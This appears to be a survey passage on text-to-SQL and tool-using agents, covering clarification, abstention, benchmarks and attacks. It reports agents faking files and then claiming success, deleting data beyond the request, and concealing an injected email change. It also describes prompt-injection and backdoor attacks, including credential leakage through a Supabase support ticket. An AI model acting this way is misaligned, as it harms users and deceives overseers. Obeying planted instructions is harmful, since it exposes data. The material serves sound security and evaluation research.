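An interface that asked about every uncertainty would be tiresome, and many of its questions would make no difference to the answer. Liang, Mei and Fan (2026), in *AskWise*, propose a rule for leaving those out. In their example, a user asks for total revenue. Three completed orders are worth $60, $10 and $30, and the amount of a fourth, pending order is missing. The user may want all orders or only completed ones:

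```sql
-- all orders
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders;

-- completed orders only
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders WHERE status = 'completed';
```

SQL's SUM skips missing values, so both queries return $100 today. They may part once somebody fills in the amount:

| Amount of the pending order | All orders | Completed orders only |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | $100 | $100 |
| $0 | $100 | $100 |
| $50 | $150 | $100 |

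AskWise combines each reading of the question with each possible correction of the data and runs the queries on copies of the database. It asks the user about a choice only after finding two combinations that differ only in that choice and give different answers. It stops once all remaining combinations give the same answer.

Suppose AskWise first runs the all-orders query with the amount set to $0 and then to $50, and gets $100 and $150. Only the amount changed, so it affects the result and AskWise may ask for it. If the user replies "$0", AskWise runs the completed-orders query at that amount, also gets $100, and returns it without asking which orders count. If the user replies "$50", all orders give $150 and completed orders give $100, so AskWise has to ask which orders count. Comparing all orders at $50 with completed orders at $0 would not have justified either question, because the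 amount and the set of orders both changed.

The sequence of the questions matters too. A user who says at the start that only completed orders count never needs to look up the missing amount.

Liang and colleagues tested the rule on 120 simulated sales tasks, each with one choice of meaning and three decisions about duplicate records. A system that answered after a single run was wrong in 580 of 1,920 trials. Asking about everything always gave the right answer but took four questions each time, 79% of which were irrelevant. AskWise was also always right and asked fewer than one question on average.

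One version of AskWise asks the user a question as soon as it finds a choice that matters, and another keeps running queries until it can prove which question is most useful. The second version ran 0.62 more queries per task and asked 0.025 fewer questions. It is better if interrupting a user once is worse than running about 25 extra queries, which seems likely on a small database and less likely where each query takes a minute.

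A simpler method would be to discard one of two readings whenever both give the same answer on the current data. To test how risky this is, the researchers took pairs of AmbiQT queries and swapped two values in a column. In 424 of 1,206 cases (35%), two queries that had agreed before the swap disagreed after it. Because the swaps were artificial, this rate does not estimate how often real corrections would make two readings disagree.

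AskWise's guarantee covers only the answer to the current request. If the pending order is worth $0, AskWise does not identify which reading the manager meant. A manager who saves the query as a monthly report may therefore get the wrong total next month if a pending order is then worth more than $0. The guarantee also depends on users answering truthfully and on the list of readings including the intended one.

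That second assumption often fails. For each of 155 sampled AmbiQT questions, two language models proposed up to four readings. Of 208 distinct reference results, one model's proposals missed 67 and the other's missed 62. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the readings that a question allows from those that a particular model can find and answer. A person who asks who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book* could mean the 1967 film or the 2016 film, but a model that knows only one of them has no reason to ask which. The paper estimates which readings are available to a model by having it propose an answer, write a more specific question that should lead to that answer, and then answer the new question. A reading counts as available if the model gives the same answer again. This method cannot detect a reading that the model never proposes.

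### Confidence thresholds

A system that can't resolve its uncertainty by asking can abstain. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) traces much of this work to hospital databases. EHRSQL introduced unanswerable questions, and a later benchmark, TrustSQL, deducted points for wrong answers. TrustSQL's score became the official measure of a 2024 competition on hospital questions. One competitor, ProbGate, filtered out questions when the model assigned low probabilities to the words of the query it had generated.

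In a simple version of such a score, a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c. If a query has probability p of being correct, running it is worth

p − c(1 − p)

on average, which is positive only if p > c/(1 + c). With c = 1, the system should answer when it is more than 50% sure. With c = 10, it should be more than 91% sure. The penalty can reverse a ranking. With c = 1, PRECISE's geography result of 77.5% right and none wrong scores 0.775, while a system that answers everything and gets 85% right scores only 0.70.

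A threshold is only as reliable as the estimate of p. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026) compared several estimates on 800 BIRD questions, using queries from GPT-4o-mini. It rated each estimate by the probability that a randomly chosen correct query gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Source of the confidence score | Result |
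|---|---|
| The query runs and returns rows | 0.500 |
| The model's own probability for the query | 0.669 |
| Agreement among eight attempts | 0.675 |
| Another language model as judge | 0.724 to 0.776 |
| Two judges from different companies, combined | 0.822 |

Successful execution did not indicate that a query was correct, since wrong queries also run. Agreement among repeated attempts was only slightly more informative, because a model may repeat the same misreading every time. Asking the model to review its own work was also unreliable. It reported at least 90% confidence in 99% of its revised queries, of which fewer than half were correct.

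Even with the best signal, the system withheld many correct answers. With two judges, it answered 27% of the questions, and 24% of those answers were wrong. Out of 100 questions, a user would get about 20 correct answers, 7 wrong ones and 73 refusals. GPT-4o-mini's queries were correct for 45% of the questions, so roughly 25 of the 73 refusals would have withheld a correct answer.

Some refusals are unavoidable. If a translator is wrong on a fraction μ of questions, even a system that detects wrong queries perfectly must refuse at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all questions to reduce the error rate among its answers to α. For this translator to reach an error rate of 24%, that minimum is about 41%. The other 32 refusals per 100 questions resulted from imperfect detection. With perfect detection, a translator with an error rate of 7% would need to refuse only about 2% of questions to reach 5%.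 Richardson's results suggest that detecting errors gets harder as translators improve, because the same judge was worse at spotting a stronger model's mistakes.

A company that uses one database can do better by training a detector on labelled queries. At a target error rate of 20%, Richardson's trained detector allowed answers to 21% of questions, compared with 9% when a general model acted as the judge and 1% when the method relied on agreement among repeated attempts. Trained detectors lost most of their advantage on databases outside their training data.

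### Statistical guarantees

Some methods attach a guarantee to the threshold. *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention* (2025) applies such a guarantee while the model is still choosing tables and columns. Its detector looks for branching points, where that choice may go wrong. For each point, it produces a set of labels that contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. Stopping this early lets the system ask about a particular table before it has written a query.

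Other methods give a guarantee for the final answer. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, tested a simple one. A model writes 50 queries for each question, software groups those that return the same result, and the share in the largest group becomes the confidence score. The software then uses questions with known answers to set a threshold such that

Pr(the system answers and is wrong) ≤ α

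for new questions of the same kind. With α = 0.10, the promise is that at most 10% of all questions will get a wrong answer. Abstentions count as harmless, so if the system answers only half of the questions, as many as one in five of its answers can be wrong without breaking the promise.

When two SQL experts judged the answers, the actual figures were 20.0% for one model and 17.2% for another. The method had learned what counts as "wrong" from a benchmark that compares results on a single database, and many wrong queries pass that comparison. Liu and colleagues also tried a stricter test on several databases. An AI model audited the additional rejections and classified only about a quarter as real mistakes in meaning. The experts also found errors in 15% to 18% of the answers that the stricter test accepted.

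The guarantee also depends on the kind of questions people ask. If the threshold was set on the finance team's questions, the guarantee no longer holds once the sales team starts using the interface or somebody changes the schema. The company would then need a new set of questions with carefully checked answers, including some with no correct query and some with two.

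## Attacks through text-to-SQL systems, 2022 to 2026

An attacker wants the interface to run a query that its owner would never approve, and can keep rewording the request until it works. Web developers faced an older form of this problem, SQL injection, and largely solved it.

### SQL injection and its standard defence

Suppose the shop's website has a box for looking up customers by name. A carelessly written program pastes whatever the visitor types between two single quotation marks in a prewritten query. A search for Marsh works, but a search for O'Brien returns an error because the database treats the apostrophe as the end of the name and tries to interpret "Brien" as SQL. An attacker who knows SQL can type a valid command after the apostrophe, and the database will run it.

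The standard defence is a parameterised query. The developer writes the query with a placeholder, and the program sends the visitor's text separately:

```sql
SELECT customer_id FROM customers WHERE name = $1;
```

The database fixes the structure of the query without using the value of `$1`, so the visitor's text can only be a name to search for. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

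This defence requires a developer to know the query in advance. Text-to-SQL systems are built for queries that developers haven't anticipated, so the user's words are meant to determine which tables the query reads, which rows it keeps and perhaps whether it deletes them. If a customer asks for everyone's orders, the model can write a well-formed query that returns them all and contains no stray apostrophe for a filter to catch.

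Language models also receive instructions and data as the same kind of text, so they lack the separation that makes placeholders work. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

Attackers can reach the model by three routes:

- A hostile user types the request.
- An outsider leaves text in the data, such as a product review, and waits for an innocent user's question to bring it to the model.
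- Someone who supplies the model tampers with its training.

In most such attacks, the language model passes the attack on to another part of the system. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) argue in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* that the underlying flaw is usually in a component that accepts the model's output without checking it, such as a database connection that runs any query it receives.

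### Commercial services in 2022 and 2023

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerabilities of Text-to-SQL Models*, tested six commercial services for three kinds of harm: revealing details of the database system, deleting a system database and tying up the server with pointless work. To limit the risk, they never tried to read or change the contents of anyone's tables.

The researchers attacked only one live service, Baidu-UNIT, a chatbot-building platform with customers in banking and aviation. The platform ran the queries it generated. Its database was read-only, and it blocked answers that contained system details and seemed to strip suspicious symbols from questions. However, it did not clean the text in table cells, and customers could upload their own tables. The researchers exploited this to work out the database's name, its software version, and the username and private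 network address of the connection. A separate test apparently put one server out of action, although others in the cluster kept working.

The other five services, ChatGPT, AI2SQL, AIHelperBot, Text2SQL and ToolSKE, wrote SQL without running it, so the researchers ran the output on their own database server. They could make all five services produce harmful commands of all three kinds, mostly by getting them to copy SQL fragments from the question into the query. It is debatable whether this is a flaw in the services, because a developer may legitimately ask for a command that deletes a database. The danger arises when a customer's software runs the output without checking it.

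Baidu's security team rated every vulnerability reported to it "Highly Dangerous". Baidu and AI2SQL paid the researchers rewards. Most of the companies fixed the problems, so these results describe services as they stood in early 2023. The tests were manual and produced no success rates.

Peng and colleagues planted backdoors in four small open models by adding poisoned examples to their training data. All 60 trigger inputs produced the planted command in every model, while accuracy on ordinary questions fell by at most one percentage point.

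### Prompt-to-SQL injection

The services that Peng and colleagues tested often copied SQL that the attacker had written. Pedro, Castro and colleagues (2023) showed in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* that an attacker could have the model write the SQL instead. They built a job advertisement website with a chatbot based on LangChain, a popular toolkit for connecting language models to other software. One version of the chatbot could run a single query per question, and the other was an agent that could run several.

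The researchers ran each of seven attacks 30 times against OpenAI's GPT-3.5:

| Result of the attack | Route | Single-query chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a table, no rules in the prompt | Typed | 100% | 100% |
| Changes another user's record, no rules | Typed | 100% | 100% |
| Reveals the table of users, no rules | Typed | 100% | 100% |
| Deletes a table despite a rule against writes | Typed | 100% | 100% |
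| Reveals another user's data despite a privacy rule | Typed | 100% | 100% |
| Hides genuine job advertisements from other users | Stored | 100% | 60% |
| Changes a user's email address and conceals it | Stored | Not possible | 100% |

The first three barely count as attacks, since the chatbot had no instructions to refuse the requests and carried them out. In the next two, the researchers added rules to the prompt. These stopped crude attempts, but more elaborate wording got past them every time. A rule in a prompt is just more input text, which the attacker's text can override, and Pedro and colleagues knew of no way to write one that was provably safe.

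The last attack is the most serious. An outsider planted text in a job advertisement. When a user asked about the advertisements, the agent changed another user's email address to the attacker's, which would let the attacker take over that account. It then answered the original question without mentioning the change.

Six other models were also vulnerable wherever they worked well enough to test. GPT-4 was the hardest to attack. It took more complicated inputs, and the researchers could not reproduce the email attack on it. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the address but then revealed the attack in their answers or got stuck in a loop. The researchers attributed this to difficulty following complex instructions, so a more capable model might have hidden the attack better.

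The chatbot's database account could read and change everything, and the model was the only safeguard. Pedro and colleagues deliberately chose this naive arrangement, so their percentages measure how well 2023 models protected a database without other safeguards, not how often attacks succeed against a system with sensible permissions. The models are also long out of date, but the same arrangement reappeared two years later in a commercial product.

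### The Supabase support ticket

Supabase hosts PostgreSQL databases, many of them for people building applications with AI tools. Its Model Context Protocol (MCP) connector lets a coding assistant query a project's database. In mid-2025 the security company General Analysis showed how an attacker could use a support ticket to leak data through this connector. Willison (2025) describes the demonstration in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*.

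An attacker posing as a customer files a support ticket containing instructions for the assistant Cursor. When a developer asks Cursor to list the latest tickets, it may follow those instructions, read a private table of access credentials and copy its contents into the ticket, where the attacker can see them.

Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. Usually a user creates it by connecting several tools. Supabase's connector supplied all three by itself, since the assistant could read the credentials, read the tickets and write to the tickets. The connector's documentation recommended a read-only setting, which would have stopped the assistant from writing the credentials into a ticket. Willison thought the documentation should have warned users about prompt injection much more explicitly.

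Supabase replied in September 2025. *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* accepts that connecting an agent to a live database without further safeguards can leak data, but adds that no customer had reported such a leak and that the problem affects any tool a language model can call. It also denies that the connector bypasses row-level security, the database rules that limit which rows an account can see. According to Willison, the assistant connected through an account that is exempt from those rules, and Supabase acknowledges that the connector had elevated privileges in this case. Both statements can be true, because a database can enforce its rules correctly and still let an exempt account see everything.

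In its reply, Supabase said it had wrapped query results in warnings not to follow any commands inside them, and had checked that weaker models obeyed the warnings. It had also experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. It said these measures "reduced risk but did not eliminate it". Its main advice became never to connect an agent to production data, though it conceded that many of its users build directly on their production databases and have no security team to stop them.

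By July 2026 Supabase offered a hosted version of the connector. The company recommends limiting it to read requests and a single project, and the addresses its dashboard generates include both limits by default. Both limits are optional, however, and a developer who omits them gives the assistant write access to every project in the account.

### Attacks on data agents in 2026

*Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive tests since then. A data agent plans an analysis, runs SQL and often Python, and writes up the results. The tests covered four open-source agents (DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA) and two commercial services, Databricks Genie Code and Google's BigQuery agent.

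The researchers sorted attacks by the attacker's goal. A hijack makes the agent do something unauthorised, such as running planted code or revealing protected records. A misleading attack leaves the agent working normally but gives it false material, so that it reports a wrong figure. A draining attack wastes computing time or money. The researchers divided these goals into seven tactics and 14 techniques, and used a language model to write 25 attacks for each technique, fitted to the tables of real databases. With repeats on different models, they ran 3,075 tests.

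A hijack counted as successful if it had any unauthorised effect. A misleading attack had to bring the reported figure within 10% of the attacker's target, and a draining attack had to use at least five times the tokens (the units of text for which models charge) or the time of a normal request. Combining the published rates for the techniques under each goal gives these averages:

| Goal | Databricks | BigQuery | Open-source agents |
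|---|---|---|---|
| Hijack | 1% | 14% | 23% to 41% |
| Mislead | 57% | 60% | 4% to 71% |
| Drain | 55% | 9% | 5% to 41% |

The low ends of the last two ranges both come from DataInterpreter. They overstate its safety, because it often failed to connect to the database and so was not exposed to the attack. BigQuery's agent could not run Python, so the researchers left out three of the techniques.

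Only one of 150 attempts to hijack Databricks' agent succeeded, a real improvement on 2023. When the agent refused, it often cited a policy it had to follow, and Wang and colleagues conclude that policies should remain visible throughout a session. Their conclusion is plausible, but Databricks also restricted the agent's access to data, and the study did not test the two protections separately.

The successful hijack on Databricks was a reconstruction attack, in which an agent combines answers that are each permitted. Suppose a user may see total tax by region but not individual records. If a region has only one taxpayer, the total for the country minus the total for all the other regions is that person's tax. Every query passes the permission check, so only a check on the whole session could catch the leak. Reconstruction attacks succeeded 12% of the time against BigQuery.

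Both commercial services were much easier to mislead than to hijack. When an uploaded document contradicted other evidence, they adopted the attacker's version in 80% to 88% of tests. In one example from the study, a column's description says to use revenue as stored, but a planted file gives a different rule that inflates the total. The agent has no rule about which source to trust and follows the file. The BigQuery figure may be somewhat high because the researchers supplied the false documents as plain text, bypassing the service's own text extraction.

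Resource-draining attacks are hard to refuse because they break no rule. When attacks succeeded in inducing a single query that required very heavy computation, the agent LAMBDA took an average of 46 times as long as normal. In one case, it accepted a query that paired every row of a 13.8-million-row table with every row of another. LAMBDA could not cancel the query and stopped responding for half an hour.

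Wang and colleagues ran DB-GPT with four different models and concluded that changing the model shifts the risk without removing it. Their figures also show a sizeable reduction in the average success rate across all 14 attack techniques, from 36% with DeepSeek-V3.2 to 17–18% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash. However, malicious SQL planted in the data succeeded more often with Claude (44% of tests) and GPT-5.2 (48%) than with DeepSeek or Gemini (24% each). None of the four was among the leading models by December 2026.

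### Defences and their costs

Wang and colleagues propose defences but do not measure any. Pedro and colleagues did, on a bookshop application with about two million customer reviews:

| Defence | Attacks stopped, of seven | Added time per question |
|---|---|---|
| A database account that can only read | 4 | Negligible |
| Rewriting each query before it runs | 2 | 1.87 milliseconds |
| Giving the model the user's own data in advance | 2 | 0.7 milliseconds |
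| A second model that inspects query results | 2 | About 0.4 seconds |

The read-only account stopped every attack that changed the database, and the model had no say in the matter. It did nothing for privacy. For that, the researchers wrote a program that narrows the model's query before the database runs it. If Okafor, customer 7, persuades the shop's chatbot to fetch the amount of every order, the rewritten query is:

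```sql
SELECT amount FROM (
  SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 7
) AS own_orders;
```

The number 7 comes from the login, so nothing Okafor types can change it. This defence adds little overhead, and it is strong if the developer has listed every sensitive table and the program recognises every way SQL can refer to one. Supplying the user's data in advance avoids the query, but it adds a lot of overhead when there is a lot of data.

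Neither method helps against stored text that distorts the answer, because the query itself is legitimate. Only the second model stopped the hidden job advertisements, by checking the rows the database returned before they reached the chatbot's model. This added 8% to 20% to the response time, which most users would tolerate. But the second model is also a language model processing hostile text, and Pedro and colleagues accept that a tailored attack could get past it.

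These results are encouraging but narrow. The researchers tested the defences on the seven attacks they were designed to stop, and did not report how often the second model rejected harmless reviews. That matters because a model that rejected everything would stop every attack. *AgentVisor* (2026) uses better measures: how many tasks the agent completes when not under attack, how often attacks succeed, and how many of the user's tasks the agent still completes under attack.

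An attacker who adapts is a much harder test than a fixed list of attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that an older standard attack broke only 2 of 80 scenarios, but after testing an adaptive attacker built on Gemini 4 Argon, it concludes that prompt injection "is not solved".

Filters on incoming text are the weakest defence, because an attacker can reword a request indefinitely. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases. Checking the finished SQL is more promising, because only a few kinds of SQL statement can delete data. Peng and colleagues recommend blocking any SQL keywords and functions that the application never needs. Such a check can reject a deletion from a chatbot that should only read data, but it cannot detect that a well-formed query for Marsh's orders came from Okafor.

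Dave and colleagues still list parameterised queries among the countermeasures, though these have limited use here. Peng and colleagues suggest extracting names and other values from the question and sending them to the database purely as data. That would stop the services from copying an attacker's SQL out of a question, but a model can still generate a harmful query itself.

Other defences try to separate instructions from data by marking retrieved text as untrusted or training models to give it less weight. According to David C, both make attacks harder, but the model still processes everything as text. Supabase's experience with its warnings supports this.

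A stronger version divides the work between two models. One sees only the user's request and decides which tools to call. The other reads the untrusted text and has no tools, so instructions in a support ticket reach a model that cannot act on them. Supabase recommends a design of this kind, called CaMeL, to companies that run their own models. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) points out that such safe patterns limit agents to queries written in advance, so developers have to predict all the data that future tasks will need. That brings back much of the restriction of the old menu systems. The paper proposes instead that the database control where query results may go, so that an agent could run any query without hostile text reaching its prompt.

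David C advises assuming that some attacks will succeed and limiting what they can achieve. Willison and Baibhav Bista arrived at a simple rule in an online discussion: a model handling someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant reading a customer's ticket could then do only what the customer could do, so the assistant in the Supabase demonstration could not have accessed the credentials. Logs also help, because attackers usually need several attempts and the failed ones leave traces.

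Limiting an agent's privileges does little against a planted document that gives a false rule for calculating revenue. The agent reads only what the user may read, runs an ordinary query and reports the wrong total. Wang and colleagues recommend that agents track where each piece of evidence came from and how much to trust it. The company still has to decide whether the finance team's column description should take priority over a newer file from a supplier.

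## Assistants that act in applications, 2023 to 2026

Assistants also cause harm when nobody is attacking them. If a customer asks to return a water bottle, an assistant with access to the shop's systems has to find the right order, check the shop's rules and make the tool call that starts the refund. It may return the wrong item, or promise a refund and never issue one. Since 2023 researchers have built many tests of assistants that book, refund, send, edit and delete. Some of these tests wrongly passed assistants that had failed the task or done nothing.

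The main example is *τ-bench* ("tau-bench"; Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. It places an agent between a customer and a company's database, with 115 tasks in a shop and 50 at an airline. The shop has 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. Its agent gets a written company policy and 15 tools, seven of which change data. A second language model plays the customer, following a hidden description of what that person wants.

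The tools enforce some of the company's rules. If the agent tries to use a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. Other rules exist only in the policy, so they protect the company only if the agent applies them correctly. For example, the airline's free baggage allowance depends on membership and cabin class, but the agent itself fills in the number of bags to charge for.

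### Failures in published tests

GPT-4o, the best model in the first tests, completed 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Yao and colleagues examined 36 of its failed shop tasks. In 55% of them, it filled in a wrong argument or gave the customer wrong information. In 25% it made a wrong decision, and in 19% it completed only part of the task.

In one case, the agent called the right tool with the wrong argument. A simulated customer wanted to exchange a lamp for a less bright one, preferably with a mains adapter. The agent chose the wrong lamp, and the customer approved the choice without checking the lamp's features. Weaker models often invented order or product numbers, and GPT-3.5 did so about twice per task. Those mistakes are easier to catch, because a database can reject a number that doesn't exist but not the valid number of the wrong lamp.

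Agents also choose the wrong tool. *TOBench* (2026), whose tasks involve PDFs, Office documents and videos, reports that some agents opened PDFs with tools meant for plain text and others called tools that did not exist.

In another failure, GPT-4o broke a company rule. The shop's exchange tool works only once per order, so the agent must first collect every item the customer wants to exchange. When one customer wanted to exchange two items, the agent exchanged the first immediately, which made the second exchange impossible. The customer had approved the first exchange without knowing the rule. When the researchers removed the policy from the prompt, GPT-4o's score in the shop fell by only 4.4 points, so most of its successes there probably came from common sense. At the airline, where the rules are less intuitive, its score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%.

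*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operate a whole desktop computer by mouse and keyboard. Agents made up missing email addresses and transfer amounts. One assumed that the user was a citizen and had a disability in order to reduce the user's taxes. In another task, the user asked for a script that would tidy a folder, and the folder contained two scripts. Agents often picked one by its name and ran it without reading it, which deleted all the files.

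The same test included requests that made no sense, such as a user asking for a 20,000-gigabyte swap partition (disk space that serves as extra memory) on a disk far too small for it. Agents tried the graphical settings and failed, then used powerful disk commands, which sometimes left the test machine unable to start.

An agent can also report success when the action has failed. *TOBench* describes agents that used a basic file-writing tool to fake an Office document. The tool call succeeds and a file appears, so the agent's report that the document is ready seems true until somebody opens the file. Searching the log for "error" would miss this failure and would also raise false alarms, because successful calls can return lines like "error: null".

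### Matching calls and comparing results

The simplest way to grade an agent is to compare its tool call with an expected one. If the shop manager asks for an email reminder about order 104, the expected call is `send_reminder` with order number 104 and email as the channel. This is quick and shows which argument was wrong. But there may be several correct sequences of calls, and a correct call does not prove that the email was sent.

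The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test, combines call matching with checks on simulated applications. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 200 of the leaderboard's verdicts and found 40 to be wrong. Some agents failed because of punctuation or fields irrelevant to the task. In other cases, the test stopped before the agent could correct an earlier mistake.

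τ-bench ignores the route and compares the final database with the expected one. It also checks that the agent's messages contain any figures the customer needed. The score for a task is

r = r_action × r_output

where each factor is 1 or 0, so the agent must pass both checks. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and know how much money two alternatives would save. The agent passes only if the return is the sole change to the database and its messages contain "54.04" and "41.64".

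This method accepts many different conversations, but it misses mistakes that leave no trace in the database. The shop's agent must get the customer's confirmation before a return, though Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could skip this step and still pass. An agent that revealed another customer's address could also pass, because looking up an address doesn't change the database.

τ-bench also rewards agents for doing nothing when the correct outcome is an unchanged database. Some of its tasks contain requests that the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, point out that an agent returning only empty responses passes all of these tasks. They make up 38% of the airline tasks, so this agent scores higher than GPT-4o there.

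### Side effects outside the check

A final-state check finds only the side effects in the data it compares. Suppose a test contains the request "delete order 104" and its designer writes two checks on the shop's orders table:

```sql
-- Is order 104 gone? Expected: 0
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE order_id = 104;

-- Are the other four orders still there? Expected: 4
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE order_id <> 104;
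```

An agent that emptied the whole table would pass the first check but fail the second. But an agent might go further than asked and delete Lindqvist from the customers table. The database would allow this because order 104 was Lindqvist's only order, and both checks would still pass.

Database benchmarks have only recently begun to cover this problem, because most contain only SELECT queries, as *Live API-Bench* (2025) notes. LiveSQLBench also includes write requests and other database management tasks. It grades SELECT queries by their results and management commands by running test cases afterward. Its full base version has 600 questions on 22 PostgreSQL databases, and another version has 480 tasks on larger databases with about 1,000 columns each. LLM Stats' *LiveSQLBench* lists a score of 40.2% for the model MiniMax M3. That figure combines reads and writes, so it does not show how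 many of the failures would have damaged data.

The multi-turn benchmark in *Rethinking Text-to-SQL* focuses more on writes. Updates to existing rows make up almost half of the operations in its 1,072 tasks.

Zhu and colleagues recommend that tests check the data that should stay the same as well as the data that should change. τ-bench does this thoroughly by comparing the entire database. This comparison would catch the deletion of Lindqvist, but not an unwanted email unless the database recorded it. It can also fail an agent over a harmless difference, as happened in the Berkeley test. Somebody still has to decide which differences matter, as with the request about Brown's manager.

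No list of checks can cover every possible side effect. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) gives the examples of an agent that puts an extra item in a shopping cart or signs the user up for a service. It recommends a separate review of everything the agent did, solely to find actions nobody requested.

### Simulated users, emulated tools and model judges

A simulated customer makes it easy to repeat a task with slightly different wording each time. For τ-bench, Yao and colleagues rewrote each customer's instructions until, as far as they could tell, only one final database state was possible. This makes marking fair, but it excludes customers who don't know what they want or whose request has two reasonable readings. In the sample the team examined, four of GPT-4o's 40 failures were still due to a mistake or an ambiguity in the customer's instructions.

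*CAST* (2026) describes τ-trait, a later version that gives the customers different personalities in 218 tasks, some of them in telehealth. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes τ²-bench, another later version. In its telecom tasks, both the customer and the agent can operate tools, so the agent has to get the customer to do part of the work, as in real technical support.

ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues published in 2023, uses a language model to simulate tools. When the agent issues a tool call, the model writes what the tool might have returned. According to Yao and colleagues, ToolEmu was designed to expose the safety risks of agents that use tools incorrectly. It lets researchers test a bank transfer, for example, without a bank or a working copy of its software. However, the language model may get the tool's behaviour wrong. Its output could show a successful transfer that a real bank would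 have blocked, or a file that the agent had already deleted. The test might then produce failures that could not happen in practice, or miss ones that could. ToolEmu's user also gives only one instruction, at the start, so an agent that asks about a missing detail cannot get an answer.

A language model can also act as the judge and assess things that are hard to write as a database check, such as whether the agent explained a refusal properly. But its standards may shift. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench, which uses such a judge, 23 times with the same model and 95 tasks, and the scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Part of that spread came from the agent, which did not behave identically each time, and the rest came from the judge, which wrote new marking criteria for every run. Experts reviewed 95 of the verdicts and disagreed with 29.

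The researchers' own test, Tool-Veritas, sensibly uses fixed checks for facts and a model judge only for the quality of the conversation. The judge cannot overrule a failed check, so a fluent message about a refund gets no credit if the refund never happened. Human experts agreed with 401 of 420 verdicts, and in the other 19 the test had been too strict. The results are only loosely comparable with those of other tests because the tasks and most of the models were different.

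### Eight successes in a row

A company that processes thousands of refunds needs to know whether an agent that succeeds once will succeed again. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k ("pass hat k") for this. It is the chance that k independent attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt, the chance of eight successes in a row is

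0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

or about 43%. Testers don't know the true chance of success, so they run each task n times and count the successes, c. They then calculate the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no failure:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If an agent succeeds in three of four attempts, both attempts succeed in three of the six possible pairs, so its pass^2 on that task is 50%.

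The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where a developer can test several versions of a program and keep one that works. It is a poor measure for refunds, because each failed attempt may have sent money to the wrong person.

Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different values of pass^k. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 43%, while one that always succeeds on 90 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other ten has a pass^8 of 90%. The second is much easier to use safely, because the company can find those ten tasks and give them to people. GPT-4o averaged 61.2% on the shop tasks, which would have given a pass^8 of about 2% if all the tasks had been equally hard for it. Its actual pass^8 was just under 25%, so it must have solved some tasks reliably and others only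 occasionally.

Newer models have improved less on consistency than on accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on airline tasks and a general assistant test. The researchers ran each task five times and scored consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Consistency was still low for all the models. Rewording the instructions also changed the results of many models, although most worked well when the researchers made tools fail or renamed the tools' fields.

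Consistency has to be read together with accuracy. On Princeton University's page for the original airline tasks, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, the agent with the lowest accuracy (21.3%) has the highest consistency (0.72) because it repeatedly fails the same tasks. An agent that does nothing would be perfectly consistent and would score 38% on pass^8.

### Audits of the tests

Of the 50 original airline tasks, 24 have known faults, including wrong answers, ambiguous descriptions and expected actions that contradict the airline's policy. The best agent on the Princeton page scores 58.8% on all 50. Scores on *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which uses only the other 26 tasks, reach 83.1%. Many apparent agent failures were therefore caused by faults in the test.

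Vaghasiya and colleagues found fewer problems in τ²-bench. Experts disagreed with 11 of 112 verdicts, all on the work of one model, Kimi K2.6. In eight of the 11, the benchmark had failed an agent that did the job. In one of these, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly added $402 and $306 and answered $708. It failed because the expected answer, $1,628, included the reservations being cancelled. In an opposite error, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without starting either return. The agent passed because the database was unchanged, which was the expected result.

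The telecom tasks appear to be less flawed. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), which used software to look for faults in 168 benchmarks, reported no major problems and five minor ones in 114 telecom tasks.

A sound test can also produce invalid results. *TAU-bench Airline* records that Princeton withdrew one agent's τ-bench scores in December 2025 because the worked examples in the agent's prompt included tasks from the test.

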